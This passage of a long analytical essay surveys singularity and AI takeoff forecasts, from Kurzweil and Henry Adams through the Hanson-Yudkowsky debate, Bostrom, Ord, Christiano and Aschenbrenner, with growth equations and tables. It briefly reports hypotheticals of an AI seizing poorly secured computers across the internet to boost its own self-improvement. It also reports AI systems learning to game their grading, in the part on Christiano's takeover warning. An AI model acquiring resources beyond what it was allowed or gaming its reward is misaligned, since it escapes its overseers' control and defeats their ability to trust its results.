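3. The world will by then be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which will buy 10^35 calculations per second.
4. The machines built in a single year will therefore have a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

Every quantity in this calculation stays finite, because an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) nevertheless quotes a version in which machine intelligence becomes "infinitely more powerful" than ours. Kurzweil chose the billionfold mark because he thought it represented a profound change. If he had chosen a millionfold and computing per dollar doubled every year, his predicted date would have been ten years earlier. The calculation also treats computing power as intelligence, which is the step that Thorstad disputes.

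In *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a writer on the forum LessWrong complains that Kurzweil's singularity is vaguer than the older idea of an event beyond which prediction fails. Kurzweil defines it as a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Vinge made a similar distinction in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), where he listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoffs. He noted that in a soft takeoff, people might not agree on when the transition began or ended.

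The most famous prediction in the 2001 essay, which The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, is that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. A pace that doubles every decade gives about this figure. If the first decade brings 20 years of progress and the second 40, the tenth brings 10,240 and the total is 20,460. This counts each decade at its final speed. If the pace instead rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800.

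The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that such reasoning soon becomes absurd. Kurzweil had written that the 20th century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the next such block would take 14 years and the one after it seven. Bess reads these as doublings and continues the series, halving each period, so that they would all be over by 2028. But Kurzweil was describing equal amounts of progress, not doublings. If the pace doubles smoothly every decade, successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These periods keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit, so the series has no final date. It is still hard to believe that such growth could continue for long, but it is not absurd in the way Bess suggests.

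Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to the publisher's description, he had predicted in his earlier books that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

### Henry Adams and Theodore Modis

People were extrapolating curves to predict dates long before there were computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal output to propose a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. Fisher and Severini report that in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

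Adams divided history into phases and supposed that each lasted the square root of the previous one's length in years. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so an electrical phase would last about 17 years and an "ethereal" phase about four. Thought would then reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two would last 20 years and about four and a half, which moves the limit to 2025.

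The method is also inconsistent, because the answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electrical phase would last 60 months, or five years, instead of 17 years. Some critics have suspected that Adams was joking, but Karl Shaddox, in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge*, thinks this is unlikely, given Adams's instincts as a historian. Both predicted dates have passed, and thought has not reached its limit.

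Kurzweil's calculation avoids this flaw, but it requires exponential growth to last until 2045. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research provided much of the data in Kurzweil's book, argues that it won't. Modis holds that anything subject to competition has natural limits, so its growth follows an S-curve. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curve will take to level off.

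This sounds like a minor disagreement, but the date depends on it. The usual equation for an S-curve is:

growth of *x* per unit of time = *r* · *x* · (1 − *x*/*K*)

Here *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. While *x* is far below *K*, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. If two quantities start at 1 and have ceilings of 1,000 and one million, their growth rates differ by only 1% when both have reached 10, yet the second can double about ten more times than the first. A forecaster can therefore hardly tell from early data which curve is right.

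Modis ran into this problem himself. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put US use at about 92% and still rising. Modis had presented his number as notional, but this should have been an easy case, since a share of the population cannot exceed 100%. Nobody knows the ceiling for technology as a whole. Hutter thinks computers are still very far from their physical limits, which leaves room for Kurzweil's curve to continue. But engineers could get stuck long before reaching them.

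### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the 2045 date in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article. According to a breakdown of their reasoning by the research group AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

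Allen and Greaves's main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more", as quoted in The Dish. Science also advances irregularly, through occasional discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself, rather than along a smooth exponential. Even a good scan of a brain would be of little use to someone who did not know how its parts behave. They thought the brake would also slow AI research.

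AI Impacts points out that they offered no measure of progress in either field. Without one, we cannot easily tell whether slow progress is too slow for a singularity by 2045. Later evidence that research productivity is falling in many fields fits their general view, but it does not establish whether that date is wrong.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, because Allen cited only the 2001 essay. His main reply was that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genes that specify it, which he estimated compress to about 25 million bytes, less than many computer programs. He attributed the brain's trillions of connections to learning and the repetition of simpler patterns. He also denied that software was standing still, citing a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than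 in 1988. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of 43,000 in that speedup.

The reply about software is stronger than the one about the genome. A short recipe can produce something very hard to understand, so the size of the genome is a poor guide to how long neuroscience will take. But AI researchers did not have to wait for neuroscience, because they took the third route and built systems from scratch, writing fairly short programs that train enormous neural networks on data. They still only partly understand the resulting networks. Allen and Greaves were right that understanding a mind is hard, but wrong to think that this would hold back AI as much as it holds back brain science.

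### Where the dates stand in December 2026

Vinge's prediction of superhuman intelligence within thirty years failed in 2023. His wider range of dates, which he reaffirmed in 2003 and 2010, runs to the end of 2030. He died in 2024. Kurzweil's first date is three years away. AI now writes much of the code for new AI, but no system can do everything that any human can do, especially if that includes physical work.

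Neither date looks eccentric any more. In January 2026, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a median date for AGI close to Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, although Lifland's was several years later. Kokotajlo and Lifland count only cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than matching everything a person can do.

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, that will not show that hardware trends alone could have predicted it. Hutter reports that estimates of the brain's computing power, including Kurzweil's, fall between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second. A supercomputer passed the lower figure in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Researchers also needed better training methods, huge amounts of data and much more money. Still, those methods only worked well once computing had become cheap, and Vinge and Kurzweil both saw early how much progress would depend on cheap computing.

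Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is nineteen years away, and his prediction requires much more than human-level AI. He expects people to merge with the machines, but so far only small numbers of patients have brain implants, mostly people with serious illnesses or injuries. AI could far surpass people by 2045 without any such merger, which would fit Vinge's idea of the singularity but not Kurzweil's.

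## The debate over a sudden takeoff

Vinge did not claim to know whether a takeoff would last a few hundred hours or several decades. In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated the question at length in blog posts. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, thought that one AI project could break through and leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also expected an enormous acceleration, but one that the whole economy would share. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely quickly.

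Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about a lot, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that long-run trends are only weak evidence about it. Their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Even so, Hanson said in 2011 that somebody ought to be working on the risk.

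### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky thought that old growth curves would be a poor guide to the progress of an AI that could redesign its own mind, because it would also be improving the process that produces improvements. In evolution and science, the products improve while that process stays almost the same. Natural selection produced cats, but cats do not change how natural selection works. Scientists build on each other's discoveries, but their brains have the same parts as those of the first farmers.

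His example was Moore's law. The people who designed the chips had neurons that ran at the same speed throughout. He argued that if minds a million times faster took over the work, progress should speed up, however steady the trend had been before, but he would not say by how much. He used to estimate when computers would match the brain, as Moravec did, but stopped when he realised that the hardware an AI needs depends on how good its algorithms are. His account therefore includes a threshold but doesn't chart the progress leading up to it or predict when it will be reached.

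Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) gives several reasons to expect a jump at the threshold, including one from human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, by his figure, and their brains have much the same layout, but only humans build cities. A few late changes to a fairly capable mind may therefore make it vastly more capable. Yudkowsky called this a light suggestion, because many small changes could have added up over the millions of years since the two lines split.

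He also argued from the same history that each step up in intelligence did not need exponentially more effort than the last. If it had, evolution should have stalled, but hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years under roughly constant selection pressure, and intelligence kept rising.

Insight could also produce a jump in capability. An AI that can tidy up its own code is useful, but Yudkowsky expected the jump to come when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. It could then do everything its designers did.

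Finally, an AI might suddenly gain far more computing power. Yudkowsky imagined one running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It then takes over poorly secured computers across the internet, or rents computers, and ends up with 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement also benefits from the extra computing power. He compared this to piling up uranium, where the physics stays the same but one more load can start a chain reaction.

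In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described the likely setting as "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team combines a few new insights with published science and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI projects of the time wrote most of their own code and borrowed little from one another, and he compared them to species, whose members share genes only with each other. A leading project could then stay ahead because its rivals would have trouble copying it.

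### Hanson's case

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The plan was good, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most people had seen, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But the team did not outpace the rest of the world. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the group dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

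*Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. A better part usually improves a complicated machine only slightly, and most improvements come from the people who build and use the machine. The world economy has more parts and more users than anything else people have made, so it should improve the most smoothly. Between 1950 and 2003, no single technology visibly changed the growth of world output.

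Over a much longer period, however, Hanson found two abrupt changes of speed:

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson used population as a stand-in for output in the hunting era. The switch to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the switch to industry made it about 60 times faster. If a third switch followed the pattern, Hanson wrote, the economy would soon double every week to every month. His own multiples give a slower range, since dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. Counting doublings also gives a rough date for the next switch. It was already overdue in 2008 when compared with the hunting and farming eras, but due around 2075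 when compared with the earlier growth of animal brains.

Hanson calculated that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. He expected the cause to be machines that could do most human mental work, probably software copies of scanned human brains. Labour earns most of the income in rich countries, so cheap artificial workers would speed up nearly everything, even if they never became cleverer than people.

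Hanson rejected the idea of a lone winner. Early humans displaced almost all their rivals, but farming spread about half through farmers taking new land and half through neighbours who copied them and intermarried. Industry began in a few places that still needed trading partners. He attributed the narrowing gap between winners and losers to information leaking more easily than it used to. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, he added that dozens of new factors had affected growth over the past few million years, but only three events had raised its rate suddenly and permanently. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more new factor, and most new factors do not have that effect.

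### Which of them history has supported

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was playing "reference class tennis", in which each side picks its favourite analogy and refuses to discuss how the new thing would work. The complaint is partly fair, because two or three transitions are a tiny sample, nobody is sure what caused them, and Hanson himself put the chance that the series would not continue at between a quarter and a half. But Yudkowsky's theory of history also has problems. He ranks writing and science as the great human innovations because they changed how people think. Hanson pointed out that few people in early farming societies could write, and that what they wrote did little to improve harvests.

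The AI industry of 2026 looks more like the one Hanson described than like a small team working in a basement. The leading companies need thousands of staff and enormous data centres, and they adopt one another's methods within months. However, Hanson also expected computer copies of human brains to come first, and nobody is close to making one. Companies instead found a general way of training neural networks that gives a single system skills in many fields. This breadth is closer to the general ability Yudkowsky emphasised, although he did not expect it to arrive in this form.

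A reader called luzr described the form of today's AI systems well, and more accurately than either of them did. In a comment on *Hard Takeoff*, luzr argued that a working AI's code would be quite small, and that its mind would consist mostly of a vast number of learned connections, which the AI might understand no better than we understand our own neurons.

### Returns on thinking and Bostrom's formula

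Hanson had asked Yudkowsky for an analysis as detailed as those in the economics of growth. Yudkowsky tried to supply a starting point in his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He explained in *New report*, which announced it, that several people had written equations for sharp speed-ups in the economy, but hardly anyone had dealt formally with Good's thesis.

The report's central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by devoting its thinking to larger, faster or better-designed minds. If the return stays high, each gain leads to a bigger one, and if it falls quickly, the process dies out. Yudkowsky used history to put limits on this return. Human evolution, for example, suggests that it did not collapse anywhere between the chimpanzee level and ours. It is harder to say whether the return holds up beyond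 our level, because there is no history of that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put a similar idea into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. When recalcitrance is high, a lot of work produces only a small gain. Before the threshold, people supply nearly all the effort, and it grows slowly. After the threshold, the AI supplies most of the effort, which grows with the AI's ability.

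Suppose the AI's ability doubles and its design effort doubles with it. If recalcitrance stays the same, improvement becomes twice as fast and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also doubles, the speed of improvement doesn't change and growth is linear. If recalcitrance halves, improvement becomes four times as fast, and if that pattern continues, ability in the model becomes infinite at a definite date.

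The formula helps sort arguments, since anyone who expects a sudden takeoff has to explain why recalcitrance would be low around the human level. Yudkowsky's appeals to spare computing power and a missing insight are both explanations of this kind. But the formula cannot show whether a takeoff would be sudden, because recalcitrance is defined as whatever relates effort to results, and in 2014 nobody could measure it for an AI that did its own research.

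According to AI Impacts, Bostrom classed a takeoff as fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He relied on surveys of researchers to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, and the formula applies only to what happens afterwards.

Whether a single project wins depends partly on how long takeoff lasts. A three-month lead matters little if takeoff lasts ten years, but if it lasts a week, the leading project can finish before anyone else starts. The outcome also depends on whether projects keep their improvements secret. According to *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a single winner is unlikely if projects share or license their improved algorithms, because anyone could then assemble a leading AI. If they keep the improvements secret, the front-runner could at some point be far more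 intelligent than its nearest rival.

### The growth equation

Economists often describe all these possibilities with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is the speed at which *A*, some measure of AI ability, is increasing. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. If *r* is 0.5, an AI four times as capable improves twice as fast in absolute terms. If *r* is 1, it improves four times as fast, and if *r* is 1.5, eight times as fast.

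Let *A* be 1 at the start and let *k* be 1 per year. The equation then gives these values:

| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

In the first column, *A* equals (1 + *t*/2)², so growth is slower than exponential. The second column shows ordinary exponential growth. In the third, *A* equals 1/(1 − *t*/2)², which has no finite value at two years. After six months, the three cases are still hard to tell apart, as are those in Eth and Davidson's toy model.

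The equation also helps clarify another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that self-improvement would either peter out or accelerate suddenly ("foom"). He thought a takeoff at a speed people could follow was unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A reader objected that simple compound growth can have any rate, so there is no sharp line between slow and fast.

A value of *r* above 1 does not by itself make a takeoff sudden. If *r* is 1.1 and *k* is still 1 per year, *A* does not become infinite for ten years. After five years it is about 1,000, compared with 148 if *r* is exactly 1 and 58 if *r* is 0.9. All three increases are startling, but they take years, and people would see them happening. If *k* were 100 per year, the same five years of growth would take less than three weeks. The size of Yudkowsky's "keyhole", the range of *r* that produces a gradual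 takeoff, therefore depends on *k*, which he declined to estimate.

The meaning of *r* varies between papers. Eth and Davidson, and Davidson and Houlden, use it for the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. In the notation of Ord's model of software research, that is λ/β, while the exponent in the growth equation is 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to check whether growth accelerates, but confusing them gives the wrong speed. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and the exponent is 1.3. If *A* and *k* start at 1, mistakenly using 1.6 as the exponent gives an infinite value after 1.7 years instead of 3.3.

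### Ideas are getting harder to find

Falling research productivity is the main force that lowers *r*. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard evidence. It measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, adjusted for their pay. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. The paper also found declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double at the same rate to keep growth steady.

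Recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make further progress, has been rising almost everywhere anyone has measured it. This is a serious problem for the idea that one insight would make all further progress easy. Sustaining Moore's law required more and more people, despite many brilliant insights along the way.

But as Eth and Davidson argue, an explosion is still possible if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of research. The chip industry took roughly four decades to increase its research workforce 18-fold. An AI workforce that doubled every six months would grow that much in about 25 months. The data come entirely from human research, where extra workers are expensive and take decades to raise and train.

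### Faster than exponential without becoming infinite

The growth equation reaches infinity at a definite date whenever *r* is above 1. Ord showed in August 2026 that this results from the form of the equation, and that accelerating growth in general need not do the same.

Ord gives a simple alternative in which *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of *A*, because researchers benefit slightly from having more colleagues. The equation becomes dA/dt = *A* log *A*. Starting from 2, with time in years and natural logarithms, *A* is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. *A* eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord later found that Kurzweil had preferred this equation in 2003, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

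Only a narrow family of equations behaves this way, so the behavior matters little on its own. It becomes important once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. The growth equation assumes that every tiny gain feeds back immediately. In reality, an AI helps design a successor, the company trains it, and only then can the successor help with the next one.

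In one imaginary project, each round of improvement takes six months and squares the AI's ability, which goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes four billion after two and a half years. This growth is far faster than exponential, but ability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

In the second project, each round adds only 1 to the AI's ability, but the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds therefore fit into one year, and ability becomes infinite at the end of it.

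Ord proves that growth of this kind becomes infinite only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite, and ability rises without limit as the rounds go on. Rounds that last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on shorten too slowly. Their total length is unlimited, so growth never becomes infinite.

The length of a round of self-improvement depends on what is being improved. Ord notes that designing a successor to today's best chip-printing technology could take decades, while improving pretraining takes months and an AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. The fastest improvements change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out while the slower ones were still under way. Once rounds stop getting shorter, progress is linear if each round adds a fixed amount and exponential if each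 adds a fixed percentage. Ord finds steady exponential growth plausible.

Fast growth today is weak evidence of where the process will end. If some measure of AI rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many economic models would imply that it was heading for infinity. Ord points out that the same pattern fits a curve that stays finite forever. He suggests that governments might require companies to report how long their rounds of AI improvement take.

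The theorem excludes a mathematical singularity under realistic conditions, but it does little to rule out an intelligence explosion. The first of the two projects would transform the world in a couple of years while staying within Ord's limits. His analysis does make a takeoff over a weekend less likely, at least for AI that has to be retrained at every step. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that few people still think an overnight takeoff is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time, but that a takeoff could happen over months.

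### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, proposed a measurable definition of a slow takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

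A slow takeoff, by this definition, is still very fast. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling, for a total of seven years. Bostrom would have called that a moderate takeoff. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* therefore separates two questions that people often confuse: whether progress is discontinuous and whether it is fast. Progress is discontinuous if it switches abruptly to a new pattern of growth, as Hanson thought the economy did when farming began. It is fast if it follows a steep curve, even a smooth one. Christiano expected AI progress to be fast and to follow a smooth curve.

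He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already change the world almost as much. Companies have strong reasons to make and sell it. A slow takeoff would therefore mean that AI has large effects sooner, and that superintelligence arrives in a world where strange things are already happening.

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He granted that every breakthrough has forerunners but denied that the forerunners have proportionate effects. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor started its chain reaction, the pile of uranium was almost the same but did nothing of interest. He also asked which company had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its value.

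Christiano and Yudkowsky also returned to the chimpanzees. Christiano argued that evolution selected for survival and offspring rather than usefulness. Technological ability appeared as a side effect, so it could appear abruptly. He said AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, and people usually improve what they are working on in small steps. Yudkowsky answered that this is a reason AI might differ from evolution, but not evidence that it will. He argued that evolution had time to add only a limited number of genes, so some fairly small change must open up many abilities at once, and AI researchers might come across it too.

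Christiano's view better describes how technology usually progresses. AI Impacts, which has looked for large jumps in the history of technology, calls them extremely rare in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, and has found no convincing argument that AGI is more likely to bring one. But it treats the question as open, and Yudkowsky's view requires only that AGI be an exception.

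Yudkowsky also objected to using world output as the measure. He expected it to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was bureaucracy, so designing one in an hour would hardly help the economy. If he is right that institutions hold back most of the gains, AI could become extremely capable while economic growth looked normal, and Christiano's definition would miss the change it was meant to detect.

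### What changed by 2026

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'* (2026). As Forbes Australia described it, the danger is that training rewards AI systems for high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading.

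Christiano's expected date has clearly moved earlier. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of AI powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Building a Dyson sphere is a different milestone from takeover, but someone who thought such AI unlikely before 2030 would probably not have warned of a high risk of takeover by 2029.

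It is less clear whether he has also changed his mind about the shape of progress. He warns about losing control of AI, which could happen during a smooth takeoff or a sudden one. The 2018 definition contains no date, so he could keep it and expect the same curve to come earlier.

But the new date is hard to fit with the old economic signs. For a complete four-year doubling of world output to end by November 2029, it must have begun by November 2025. Output grew by only about 3% in the first of those years, so it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the other three. A takeover within Christiano's three years would almost certainly come before the boom that was supposed to warn of it.

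That could happen in two ways. AI might improve smoothly inside the companies while the rest of the economy lags behind, in which case Christiano was right about the technology but too optimistic about how visible it would be. Or there might be a late jump, as Yudkowsky expected. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed fits the first possibility better, because it describes an acceleration that is already under way and has so far barely affected world output, but it doesn't rule out a later jump. In either case, growth statistics would give very little warning, so most of the warning would have to come from evidence inside the companies.

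## Two extrapolations from trends: "Situational Awareness" and "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about what would happen once AI took over the work of improving AI, but neither based a date on measured progress in AI itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that uses measured progress to put AGI at about 2027 and superintelligence soon after. Nine months later, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse used many of the same trends in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" to argue for a similar future, with much looser dates.

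### Counting the orders of magnitude

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first main essay of the series, Aschenbrenner measures progress in "effective compute". This is the computing power that goes into training a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing, effective compute rises by one order of magnitude (OOM), just as if the company had used ten times as much computing power. He counts three sources of progress:

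1. **Computing power.** OpenAI used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing to train GPT-4 (2023) as to train GPT-2 (2019). The longer trend is about half an OOM, or a bit over threefold, each year. Most of that comes from companies spending more, since Moore's law alone gives only 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade.
2. **Algorithmic efficiency.** Image recognition algorithms also improved by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021, and the research group Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models.
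3. **"Unhobbling".** Models often have abilities that they cannot use because of some obvious handicap. Developers can remove it by letting a model reason step by step before it answers, for example, or by giving it a web browser.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
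| Unhobbling | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner describes the forecast period as four years, and his trends would add only 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in that time. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly five years before the end of 2027, so his best guess of 5 OOMs is close to the trend.

Unhobbling has no number in the table because Aschenbrenner could not put it on the same scale. He thought the gains were roughly as large as those from computing power. On one set of tasks from METR, GPT-4's success rate rose from 5% for the raw model to nearly 40% with further training and better tools. He expected the largest gain to come from longer thinking. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. A model that could use millions would do the equivalent of months of work.

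Aschenbrenner translated effective compute into ability by comparing the models with schoolchildren. GPT-2 could string together a few plausible sentences but had trouble counting to five, so he called it a preschooler. GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic, like a child in elementary school. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on their own exams, so he called it a smart high schooler. Roughly 5 OOMs had taken the models from preschool to the end of high school. He reasoned that another 5 should bring a similar jump, probably taking them past people with PhDs. With enough unhobbling, such a model would be an agent that could join a company and work alone on a project for weeks.

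Aschenbrenner defined AGI as AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and called its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Elsewhere in the essay, he described AGI as able to do basically any job that people can do remotely. That definition is much more demanding, but the rest of his argument depends only on the first one.

"Situational Awareness" warns that its error bars are large. It gives no median date for AGI, only that the most likely year should fall later this decade or so. It argues that we should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI needs, rather than how many years, and that the 2020s will get through those orders of magnitude unusually fast. That pace cannot continue, because spending cannot keep multiplying once a single cluster of chips costs a trillion dollars, and engineers can specialise chips for AI only once.

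Suppose AGI needs between 1 and 10 more OOMs, with each whole number equally likely. If the next five OOMs take a year each and the five after that take five years each, there is a 50% chance of AGI within five years, and the other 50% is spread over the following 25 years. Someone who reasons this way can name an early year as the most likely and still think AGI may be decades away.

### A decade of research in a year

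In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner quotes Good's argument and then estimates how many artificial researchers there would be:

1. By 2027, companies will have the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which cost about $1 an hour each.
2. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from a leading model, so all these chips together could produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
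3. A person thinks at perhaps 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips could do the thinking of nearly 200 million people.
4. If companies reserve half the chips for experiments, that leaves roughly 100 million researchers, who work day and night.

A leading AI company in 2024 had a few hundred researchers. Aschenbrenner rounds the increase in researchers to a millionfold and argues that it should speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold. At the old rate, a decade of progress is five orders of magnitude. A tenfold speed-up would fit that decade into a year, producing another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from AGI.

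Up to 2027, the forecast growth in effective compute extends measured trends, and only the translation into school years is guesswork. After that, the forecast is no longer an extrapolation, because it requires algorithmic efficiency to improve by 5 OOMs a year instead of half an OOM, which nobody has observed. The tenfold speed-up is Aschenbrenner's judgement of what an unprecedented workforce could do. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, that estimated a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. At the low end, the decade of progress would take five years.

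Aschenbrenner also set out a slower version, in case the last parts of a researcher's job are the hardest to automate:

| Period | What AI does in AI research | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Works almost as an engineer, with blind spots | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2027–28 | Automates more than 90% of the work | more than 3 times |
| 2028–29 | Automates all of it | more than 10 times, leading to superintelligence |

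He expected the acceleration to spread from AI to robotics and then to science and industry, so that the 2030s might see as much technological change as the whole 20th century.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes that last idea its main claim. It asks readers to imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would have had a tenth of the time to make the same decisions, which is why most of the paper is about preparation.

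MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from the growth of research effort. They estimate that the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. Meanwhile, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could support 25 times as many AI workers every year. That is growth of 2,400% a year, so MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort is growing about 600 times faster than human effort. Measured by doubling time, the gap is smaller, at roughly 80-fold, because AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years.

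The next table applies their growth rates to an imaginary world in which AI starts out doing a thousandth as much research as people.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1,040 | 25 | 6% |
| 2 | 1,082 | 625 | 60% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 15,625 | 880% |

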